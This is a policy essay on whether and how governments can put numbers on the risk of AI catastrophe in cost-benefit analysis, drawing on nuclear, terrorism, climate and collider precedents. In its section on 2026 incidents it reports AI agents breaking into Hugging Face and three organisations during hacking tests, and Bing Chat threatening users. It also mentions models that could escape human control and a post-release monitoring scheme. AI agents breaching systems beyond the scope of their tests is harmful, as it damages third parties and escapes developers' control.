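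Terrorists can also switch targets in response to the rule. Commenters on the training rule warned that protecting some places could push attackers towards less protected ones. TSA replied that an attacker's intentions are only one part of the risk, and that it had focused on where attacks would do the most damage. But if half of the prevented attacks moved elsewhere and did the same harm, the rule would have to prevent twice as many to cover its cost.

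### Extreme warming

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Once a government has adopted a figure, an agency can multiply it by the tons of emissions a rule would prevent, without doing its own climate modelling. No comparable official figure exists for AI risk.

To produce the carbon figure, analysts forecast emissions, estimate how much warming they will cause, and then estimate the effects of that warming, such as lost income and illness. Phillips-Robins points out that every step is open to doubt, and cites experts who consider the final figures "little more than a guess". He also wrote in 2022 that some of the models behind the official US figure left out extreme outcomes.

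An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an extra ton does $50 of harm in most possible futures, but $5,000 in a future with extreme warming, which has a 2% chance. The expected harm is:

**0.98 × $50 + 0.02 × $5,000 = $149**

A model that leaves out extreme warming gives $50. If officials average two such models with one complete model, they get $83. They would get the same figure from the complete model alone if they cut the chance of extreme warming from 2% to 0.67%. Averaging in models that ignore extreme warming therefore has the same effect as assigning it a lower probability, even though nobody has argued for that lower probability.

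Adding extreme warming to every model would require uncertain estimates of how likely it is and how much one more ton of emissions adds to the harm. The second estimate resembles the effect of an AI rule, because a ton matters only insofar as it makes extreme warming more likely or more severe. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme losses can dominate the calculation if the tail is fat enough, meaning that such losses are less rare than usual.

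Climate analysts have better evidence than AI assessors for the early steps, because they can measure emissions and temperatures and test a climate model against past warming. They are most like AI assessors in the last step, when they estimate the damage at temperatures that no modern economy has experienced.

### A collider that might destroy the Earth

In 1999 some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Most physicists thought established theory ruled this out, but two groups also tried to put an upper limit on the probability without relying on theory alone.

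They relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions easily made killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist and astronomers would see many more exploding stars. Wit Busza and his colleagues based their bounds on the Moon's survival, and Arnon Dar and his colleagues used the rate of stellar explosions.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the bounds by the world population of about six billion. The figures cover the collider's planned ten years of operation.

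| Upper bound on the probability | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|
| Busza group, least cautious assumptions: 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar group, main bound: 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza group, intermediate assumptions: 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza group, most cautious assumptions: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar's group called its main bound, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, "safe and stringent". If officials are risk-neutral about deaths, a risk of that size is as bad as the certain death of 120 people, and if they are risk-averse, it is worse. Kent thought the government would never have approved an experiment that was certain to kill that many. At the $10 million per life used earlier, the expected loss at this bound is $1.2 billion.

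Kent mainly complained that nobody had used the size of the loss to work out what probability would be acceptable. The first version of the Busza paper gave bounds ten times weaker than the revised version, and said that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version, written after Kent objected, removed such remarks and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

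He derived a limit of his own from British policy on radioactive waste. Regulators there wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly chance of a serious accident until it fell below 1 in a million, and such an accident might kill about five people. Applying the same expected number of deaths to the whole population gives:

**1/1,000,000 × 5 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ a year**

Dar's main bound, spread over ten years, is about two million times higher than Kent's limit. Kent made his limit another ten million times stricter by counting the people who would never be born, although he accepted that this step was controversial.

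The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Busza bounds are set at the level of risk where cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. Even at that risk, there is a 37% chance, exp(−1), that they would have made none, so the Moon could easily have survived by luck. Excluding a level of risk with 95% confidence requires an average of about three strangelets, which would make the bounds about three times higher.

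The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Other physicists proposed comparing the risk with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Kent put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. He took more seriously the objection that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He agreed that they might justify taking a risk, but said they would not make it negligible.

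The bounds are upper limits, and the probability of disaster may be zero, so Kent's argument does not show that the collider was dangerous. Busza's group said in their revised paper that the theoretical arguments for safety were convincing enough by themselves, and Kent did not assess that claim.

He also describes an older case in which the physicist Arthur Compton did name a limit. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million. The technical study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contained no such probability, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, suspected Compton had made the figure up.

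### What an AI assessor can borrow

| Field | What made a number possible | Is it available for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Failure records for components, and tested models of how accidents develop | Only for some steps |
| Terrorism | A method that needs no attack probability | Yes |
| Extreme warming | Models adopted by the government | No |
| Colliders | Natural events similar to the experiment | No |

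The nuclear method is the most tempting one to copy, but analysts would have data for only the early links in a chain that ends in an AI catastrophe. Developers can measure how often a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, or how often it ignores an instruction to stop. Nobody has comparable records for later links, such as whether someone acts on the advice, builds a working weapon and gets past the authorities. If an analyst needed four such links and could estimate the probability of each only to within a tenfold range, the product could vary by a factor of 10,000.

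Test results also go out of date faster than records of pump failures because developers keep replacing their models. Many of the feared AI disasters involve a person who intends harm or a system that works around its safeguards, so they resemble the sabotage that NRC staff left out.

Break-even analysis avoids these problems, as long as the assessor chooses a severity for the catastrophe and states it.

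## Why do assessors leave AI catastrophe unquantified?

Officials who have explained why they left out numbers mostly blame a lack of evidence. In 2023 British officials said they could not accurately estimate the effects of AI regulation, and their consultants thought it impossible to put a money value on the harm prevented. Other explanations include narrow mandates, permissive court rulings and the fear of publishing a number that critics will attack. These are inferences, either made by outsiders or based on how officials wrote their assessments.

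### No accident record

A clean safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had a 28% chance of failure, nine in a row would succeed 5% of the time. People have now used ChatGPT and similar systems for about four years without an AI disaster that killed a million people. If the yearly risk were constant, that record would only rule out a risk above about 53%, with 95% confidence, so it gives an assessor almost no help in telling a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000.

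Asking experts creates a different problem, because the assessor has to combine widely differing estimates. Suppose half of a panel puts the yearly chance of the million-death disaster at 1 in 1,000, and the other half puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, because the high estimates dominate it. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is about 1 in 32,000. If the hypothetical testing rule removes 10% of the risk, its yearly benefit is $500 million using the ordinary average and $32 million using the geometric mean. The rule costs $50 million, so it passes only if the assessor uses the ordinary average.

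Some researchers think nobody should try to quantify the risk. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions.

The lack of evidence is a good explanation for the missing probability, but not a complete one, because British officials published cost assumptions for which they admitted having no evidence. They also left out a break-even value, which American security agencies calculate for terrorist attacks without knowing how likely an attack is.

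### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

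These incidents give assessors a count of one kind of harm, break-ins by AI systems during developers' own tests. To calculate a frequency, they also need the number of comparable tests, including those in which nothing went wrong. The count itself is debatable, because assessors could count the four victims or the more than 700 attacking agents, although the agents worked together and so were not independent failures.

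Companies also partly control what outsiders learn. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. An assessor who relied on published incidents might therefore underestimate how often systems misbehave.

None of this gives a frequency for disasters that kill 50 people, California's threshold, let alone a million. Analysts could in principle extrapolate from small incidents to large ones, but the result depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as damage grows. Suppose AI causes ten incidents a year that each do at least $1 million of damage. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, the yearly chance of a disaster that does at least $10 trillion of damage is 1 in a million. If they become only three times rarer, the chance is about 1 in 220. A handful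 of break-ins cannot show which pattern holds, and the largest disasters may have different causes.

### What a rule would change

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline probability of catastrophe, an assessor would still need to know how much a reporting or audit duty would reduce it. British officials gave a similar reason in 2023, when they said they could only guess how regulators would apply the proposed principles.

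Companies currently have a reason not to write down known dangers, because a court might later use the documents against them. Casper and colleagues describe how a legal duty to document risks and let outsiders examine the documents could give developers a reason to manage those risks better. This is plausible, and researchers could test parts of it by checking whether developers run more tests or delay more releases once the duty applies. But these checks would only measure behaviour, so an assessor would still have to guess how much each extra test lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

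The same paper also answers the objection that such duties are too burdensome, arguing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments and staged releases. These commitments lower both the estimated cost and the estimated benefit of a rule, because voluntary measures belong in the baseline. The benefit would be larger if developers were likely to abandon their commitments under competitive pressure, so an assessor would also need to estimate that likelihood.

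### Mandates and dates

Assessors usually count effects on the problem that ministers or legislators have asked them to solve. In the UK government's 2023 assessment, officials discuss existential risk when they explain why the market fails, but they leave catastrophe out of the harms that the policy should tackle. They list those harms under three headings: risks and hidden costs, weak investment and adoption, and the danger that the British AI industry will become less competitive.

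Under the first heading, the assessors discuss deepfakes, pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and video recommendations that encourage addiction, but do not return to existential risk. The other two headings are about the growth of the industry. This may explain why the only benefit they priced was extra profit for AI firms, though this is an inference from the document's structure. In the United States, the law behind the Commerce Department's reporting rule similarly encouraged officials to describe the rule's benefits in terms of national defence.

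Timing is a weaker explanation. The British assessment came out early, in March 2023. Later that year, the government published its own study of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says was the first formally published by any government. But British officials were already writing about human extinction in March, and American officials still gave no probability in 2024, when they proposed collecting information on models that could escape human control.

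### Permission to stop

Official guidance often lets assessors stop when more analysis would cost too much or add too little. The British assessment relied on such a rule, citing guidance that permits qualitative analysis when evidence is limited. This stated reason applies to ordinary harms as well as catastrophe.

OMB used similar reasoning when it revised Circular A-4 in 2023. It accepted that its discount rate might be too high because of taxes on bond interest and the small chance of a government default, but it made no adjustment because it thought the potential for error outweighed the benefit. It also said that agencies should treat any risk their certainty equivalents do not capture as a non-monetised effect.

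However, OMB said whether each suspected error would raise or lower the discount rate. Someone assessing an AI regulation could do the same without inventing a probability, by writing that the total leaves out the value of preventing a catastrophe and so is probably too low.

OMB also rejected comments that opposed quantitative methods for dealing with uncertainty. When one group of economists called certainty equivalents "highly impractical", OMB replied that the method was not new and cited an Agriculture Department proposal on poultry farmers' contracts. The 2023 guidance therefore allowed agencies to quantify uncertain effects, although they still needed probabilities.

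The Information Quality Act may make American officials more cautious about publishing numerical estimates. It lets people affected by information an agency publishes request corrections. A company could more easily challenge a stated probability of 1 in 10,000 than a paragraph that calls a danger serious. The act does not ban uncertain estimates, and the idea that it influences AI assessments is a guess about officials' motives.

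### What Baltimore Gas allows

Phillips-Robins suggests that the courts have contributed to the neglect of extreme risks by letting agencies round some of them down to zero. In *Baltimore Gas*, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court allowed something close to this, but under conditions that an AI assessment might not meet.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions, including licences for nuclear plants. Every plant produces waste that needs permanent storage, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to assess the fuel cycle once and give its licensing boards a standard table. In that table, the NRC assumed that none of the most dangerous waste would escape from long-term storage.

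The NRC knew the zero in its table might be wrong. It based the table on burying waste in salt deposits, which it considered the most likely method, but water could enter the deposits and carry radioactive material out. It was also uncertain whether anyone would find a suitable site, and the NRC called the evidence "tentative but favorable". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. An appeals court ruled against the NRC because licensing boards had to use the zero, so the uncertainty could never affect a decision about any plant.

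The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) gave three main reasons in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. First, the NRC had adopted the zero only for licensing individual plants, and separate programmes dealt with choosing a disposal method and site. Second, the zero was one entry in a table that was cautious overall, since the NRC assumed elsewhere in it that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Third, the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where courts should be most reluctant to overrule an agency.

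The NRC's staff had identified events that could break open the store, estimated their probabilities and modelled how contaminated water would spread. They concluded that the risk, calculated as probability times consequences, was small. The NRC also disclosed the main uncertainties. O'Connor agreed that an agency must let all significant environmental risks influence its decision. No party seriously disputed that the store would most likely not leak.

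An agency that never mentioned AI catastrophe could not claim to have followed the NRC's example. Describing the danger without entering a value for it would give an agency a better case, but it would still lack the NRC's calculations and deliberate overestimate of other harms. The ruling also concerned environmental review and does not require anyone to use a zero. It has no force in Britain, where officials also left catastrophe out of the totals.

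Courts' deference to agencies on uncertain science could also protect an agency that published a probability. If a company sued over an AI rule because the agency had counted a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the agency could cite the same passage in *Baltimore Gas* about the frontiers of science. The agency would still have to explain its reasoning, and a court might find the reasoning inadequate. But *Baltimore Gas* makes a well-explained estimate easier to defend, so the case is not a convincing reason to leave the number out.

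### A number that everyone can attack

Officials may also avoid publishing a probability because they expect companies to call it alarmist and safety campaigners to call it complacent. Officials do not have to admit to this motive, so the best evidence for it is what happened to other contested numbers.

OMB's draft revision used 1.4 as its measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. One commenter cited newer research that might support a higher figure, while others thought 1.4 was too high or that OMB had too little evidence for it. OMB then recalculated the figure from 1,636 estimates in 158 studies and got 1.4 again. A probability for AI catastrophe would likely attract at least as much criticism, and officials would have no comparable set of studies to defend it.

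But OMB did publish its number, and HM Treasury for years used a 1% allowance for "catastrophic risk" without specifying how much of it was existential. Both calculations needed a value. An AI assessment can reach a total without a catastrophe probability, so an official can leave the number out and avoid the argument over it. I suspect this matters more than fear of criticism alone.

Phillips-Robins lists broader reasons why governments neglect extreme risks. People tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a distant disaster. Countries can also benefit from other countries' precautions without paying for them. These reasons may explain why governments pass few rules against catastrophe, but they explain less well why British officials wrote about extinction and then left it out of their calculations.

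### Is it right to leave the number out?

An official can defend leaving the number out because a guessed probability could outweigh everything else in an assessment. For the invented testing rule, whether the benefit exceeded the cost would depend entirely on the guess. An agency could pick a high probability to justify the rule or a low one to reject it, and readers might then mistake the total for a finding. In the nuclear waste case, NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky objected to the table partly for a similar reason. He wanted the agency to decide openly whether it should license reactors at all while the waste problem remained unsolved, rather than obscure its answer with a table of numbers.

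The argument against leaving catastrophe unquantified is that assessors do not apply the same caution to costs. The UK government quoted an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025, but described the expected reduction in harm only in words. Frontier Economics estimated that a central AI regulator could cost Britain £3 billion more in lost AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to existing regulators' rules. When assessors add up the money values, a benefit without a number counts as zero. The total is therefore too low for a rule that makes catastrophe less likely, and may be too high for one that drives development to less careful firms.

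I find the second argument more convincing as a criticism of the totals, but it does not justify inserting a guess. An assessor could leave the probability out, state the likely direction of the error and publish a break-even value.

Policymakers and researchers also disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate at all. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued the same year that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

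Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They also complain that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that it did not list. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't make it wrong, and Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

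The two sides are closer than this criticism suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, and that some of those rules need careful cost-benefit analysis. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration and reporting produce the missing evidence and the main drawback is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group also supported a registry and incident reporting, but did not say what role regulators should have in them.

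The Commerce Department's reporting rule was a process rule in this sense, and its estimate of 5,000 hours a year supports the claim that such rules can be cheap. Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 also roughly fits the distinction, since that law relies heavily on reporting. But reports that contain only a developer's general reassurances would not help an assessor estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

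Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. A British assessor waiting for better data would therefore have depended mostly on what developers chose to disclose.

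## How large would the probability have to be to change the result for an AI rule?

Suppose an AI rule costs $500 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk it targets. Preventing a disaster that kills 10 million people would justify that cost only if the disaster's yearly probability without the rule were at least 1 in 20,000. If the rule targeted accidents that kill 50 people instead, more than three would have to happen every year. These thresholds come from break-even analysis, the method American security agencies use for terrorism rules. The rule and its effects are invented, so the figures are only illustrative.

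### One rule, two kinds of disaster

The calculation values a statistical life at $10 million, a round figure that the US government generally uses, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Ten million deaths then amount to a loss of $100 trillion, and the rule covers its cost if it lowers the yearly probability by:

**$500 million ÷ $100 trillion = 1 in 200,000**

A rule can at most eliminate the risk, so 1 in 200,000 is also the lowest baseline probability at which this rule could pay for itself. If the yearly chance of the disaster were 1 in 1,000,000, eliminating the risk would prevent an expected loss of only $100 million a year. If the rule removed only a tenth of the risk, the baseline would have to be ten times higher, or 1 in 20,000.

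Now suppose that the rule is meant to prevent accidents that kill 50 people and do $1 billion of damage, roughly the severity at which California's SB 53 applies. Each accident is a loss of $1.5 billion:

**$500 million ÷ $1.5 billion = one third of an accident a year**

The rule has to prevent one such accident every three years. If it prevents a tenth of them, at least 3.3 would have to happen each year without it.

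Officials could check that baseline quickly, unlike a baseline of 1 in 20,000. If accidents happened 3.3 times a year on average, the chance of a year without any would be about 4%, so a single year without an accident would cast serious doubt on the estimate.

Severity can matter more than probability. Suppose an official thinks the 50-death accident has a 10% chance of happening each year and the 10-million-death disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the rule cuts each risk by a tenth, the reduction is worth $15 million a year for the accident and $1 billion a year for the disaster. The disaster accounts for almost all of the benefit even though it is 1,000 times less likely.

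If a rule reduced the risk of both the smaller accidents and the larger disaster, neither benefit would have to cover the rule's whole cost. If the smaller accidents happened once a year and the rule prevented a tenth of them, that benefit would be worth $150 million. The other $350 million would have to come from preventing the larger disaster, whose baseline probability would then need to be about 1 in 29,000 instead of 1 in 20,000.

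### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Yearly chance needed for a disaster with 10 million deaths | Accidents needed each year, with 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 3.3 |
| The rule costs $1 billion a year | 1 in 10,000 | 6.7 |
| A life is valued at $5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 |
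| A tenth as many people die | 1 in 2,000 | 4.8 |
| The rule removes 1% of the risk | 1 in 2,000 | 33 |
| Benefits come ten years after costs, discounted at 7% | 1 in 10,000 | 6.6 |

Officials can usually agree on the value of a life to within a factor of two or three, but they might disagree a hundredfold about how much of the risk a testing rule removes. If one official thinks the rule removes 10% of the risk and another thinks it removes 0.1%, the second needs a baseline probability of catastrophe of 1 in 200 to approve it, a hundred times what the first needs. They could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the rule even if they agreed on how dangerous AI is.

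The death toll has little effect on the threshold for the smaller accident, because two-thirds of that loss is property damage. For the larger disaster, counting only the American dead, who make up 4% of the total, would raise the required baseline probability from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 800.

### What a delay could cost

So far the only cost counted is the $500 million developers spend on complying. But the rule might also delay useful products. Suppose the new medicines that AI systems help discover each year would save 6,000 lives a year, and the rule delays them by a month. About 500 people would die who would otherwise have lived, a loss of $5 billion at the same $10 million per life.

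This could easily reverse the result. Take a baseline of 1 in 10,000 for the disaster that kills 10 million people, with the rule still removing a tenth of the risk:

| | Compliance cost only | With the delayed medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly benefit | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost | $500 million | $5.5 billion |
| Net benefit | $500 million | −$4.5 billion |
| Baseline needed to break even | 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,800 |

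An assessor would need evidence both for the one-month delay and for the share of risk the rule removes. A rule that applies only to the most capable models might not delay medicines if researchers could keep using older models. It might even speed up innovation if it prevented an accident that would have led to a ban or a boycott.

Compliance costs might also cause deaths indirectly, because people with less income spend less on their own safety and health. In *Important question*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, recommends comparing these deaths with the deaths a rule prevents. If every $100 million of lost income leads to one death, a rule that costs $500 million a year would cause five deaths a year. At the break-even point, the invented rule prevents an average of 50 deaths a year, so it would easily pass this test. Simply adding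 the five deaths to the $500 million would count some of the loss twice, because the lost income already includes the money people would have spent on safety.

### The argument that governments should already spend more

Shulman and Thornley put probabilities into this kind of calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument does not depend on valuing people who have not yet been born.

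They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the probability, they combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

**1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%**

Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% a decade. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then destroy humanity's long-term potential. That outcome differs somewhat from five billion deaths, since an AI system might take permanent control without killing most people.

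Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, because at least five-ninths of the world's population would die in such a catastrophe. They value a life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit as if all of it came at the end of the decade:

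**0.055% × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion**

The benefit exceeds the cost even though they count only American lives. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. If we assume that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

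The assumed risk reduction is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This illustrates what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, but it isn't evidence that the package would achieve one. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600 over the decade. If it achieved only half the reduction they assume, its costs would exceed its benefits on those assumptions.

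The result is also less informative about AI than the headline probabilities suggest. Measures on AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures without estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, while there is no such record for AI disasters.

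Still, $10 billion is small compared with the possible loss. Under the same cautious values, the AI measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's 10% is right and the risk is constant over time, that reduction is about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler starting point. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified.

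The $100,000 is the value per person of removing the whole 1% risk. For 330 million Americans, that comes to $33 trillion. The hypothetical rule, at $500 million a year, would cost $10 billion over 20 years, so before discounting it would break even if it removed about 1/3,300 of the risk. Someone who accepts the 1% estimate therefore needs only modest confidence in the rule to support it. But Jones's calculation does not show that the risk is 1%, or that any particular rule would reduce it.

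### Replies to the argument

A package of measures can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail. Governments can fund measures separately, so each one added should be worth its own cost. One measure can also reduce the benefit of adding another. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research and a system for detecting pathogens would each halve a 1% risk, so whichever comes first removes 0.5 percentage points and the other removes only 0.25.

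The case is also weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States. At £2 million per life, the same reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be worth about £77 billion to Britain before discounting, far less than the cost of the whole package. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost, which would also justify measures that are too expensive even for the United States, but this works only if enough countries agree to pay.

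One could also object that the value of a statistical life is the wrong measure. Health economists often value a year of life in good health instead. At $100,000 per year, the package's benefit falls to about $412 billion, barely above its cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, but Shulman and Thornley think that figure is out of date and that many of the individual measures would pass even then.

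A broader objection is that governments should not use these probabilities at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, to restrict openly released AI models, a government would have to persuade the companies and users who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative risk. The essay accepts forecasting as an academic activity and as a help to private decision makers.

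This objection is strongest against rules that ban something or put most of the cost on a few people, and weaker against publicly funded safety research, whose cost is spread across taxpayers. Break-even analysis partly avoids the problem because officials do not have to endorse a forecast. But an official who approves the $500 million rule solely to prevent the larger disaster still has to believe that the rule lowers the disaster's yearly probability by at least 1 in 200,000, and explain why.

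### Proposals for producing the missing numbers

Recent proposals would give officials more than a single forecaster's judgement. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting, the work of judging and pricing risks. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. A separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely each one was and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would summarise the results. The teams would repeat the process regularly so that events nobody had imagined before could enter the calculation.

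The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, so that insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues start with a standard insurance model, in which events happen at random at some average rate and cause losses of varying size. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. To assess a rule, underwriters could price every scenario with and without it, and the difference would be its benefit. Detailed scenarios would help because an underwriter could see at which step a test or a report might have stopped the disaster.

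The Atlanta exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses. Insurers were told to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they did not have to say how likely it was. For AI, underwriters would have to estimate that probability without past claims. They could also miss much of the danger if the writers failed to imagine it, or overestimate it if vivid details made a story seem more likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency. Their proposal is supported by a mathematical model, and they do not claim in their summary to have tried it on a real rule.

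*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) uses scenarios to explore how the cost of AI accidents could change AI's net benefits for a country and for the world. An assessor could use similar scenarios to test whether a rule would be worthwhile under low, medium and high accident costs. This would be most useful for accidents that happen fairly often, because for a rare disaster the assessor would still have to decide how likely the high-cost scenario was.

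*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a way to monitor an AI system after its release and keep it within a risk budget. The method divides the system's expected harm among its data, hardware and model, and the budget limits how much each may contribute. The monitoring software predicts how the system will behave and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two differ, the software updates its estimate of which component is responsible and can restrict the system's use of that component.

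A risk budget sets a limit on acceptable risk but does not measure how large the risk would be without a rule. If a regulator allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the benefit of enforcing that limit would depend on whether the risk had previously been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 900,000. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that the software cannot directly observe the probability of harmful outcomes or the size of the losses. It infers ratings from the system's behaviour, and the mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. They demonstrate the method on an "illustrative example" rather than a government rule.

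Officials could test the underwriting proposal fairly cheaply on a rule that already has a published assessment, such as the Commerce Department's reporting rule. Two groups of underwriters could price the same scenarios independently. An assessor could use the range if their estimates of the risk reduction differed by a factor of three, but if they differed by a factor of a thousand, the exercise would have done little to narrow the uncertainty.

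## Does cost-benefit analysis still work when the worst case is extinction?

Some critics think that cost-benefit analysis breaks down when the worst case is extinction, and better estimates of AI risk would not satisfy them. One objection is that such events have no well-defined probability, and others are that the expected loss has no limit or that nobody can price the end of humanity. Analysts have replies to all of these objections and can usually still calculate a total, but it depends heavily on a few assumptions, such as the largest loss they allow.

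### Does every event have a probability?

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some events "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". His examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later. He meant that he had no numbers for these events, rather than numbers he had little confidence in. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think that it applies to catastrophes in general, including "our subjection to robots", and that people can discuss such events only by telling stories about them.

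Phillips-Robins rejects this view, using an argument by Milton Friedman. People may say they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, so they must think the chance is very small. Officials are in the same position, because doing nothing about a danger is also a choice.

A related argument, the Dutch book, uses bets. Suppose a woman will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $60 for another worth $100 if it stays dry. She pays $120 for both and gets $100 back whatever the weather. To avoid a sure loss, her probabilities for rain and dry weather must add up to one. Critics reply that she could refuse to bet, but an official has to choose a policy.

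These arguments show that officials act as if they had a probability, but not that the probability is accurate. The Dutch book argument rules out only inconsistent probabilities. One official could put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, and both would be consistent as long as each official's probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe added up to 1.

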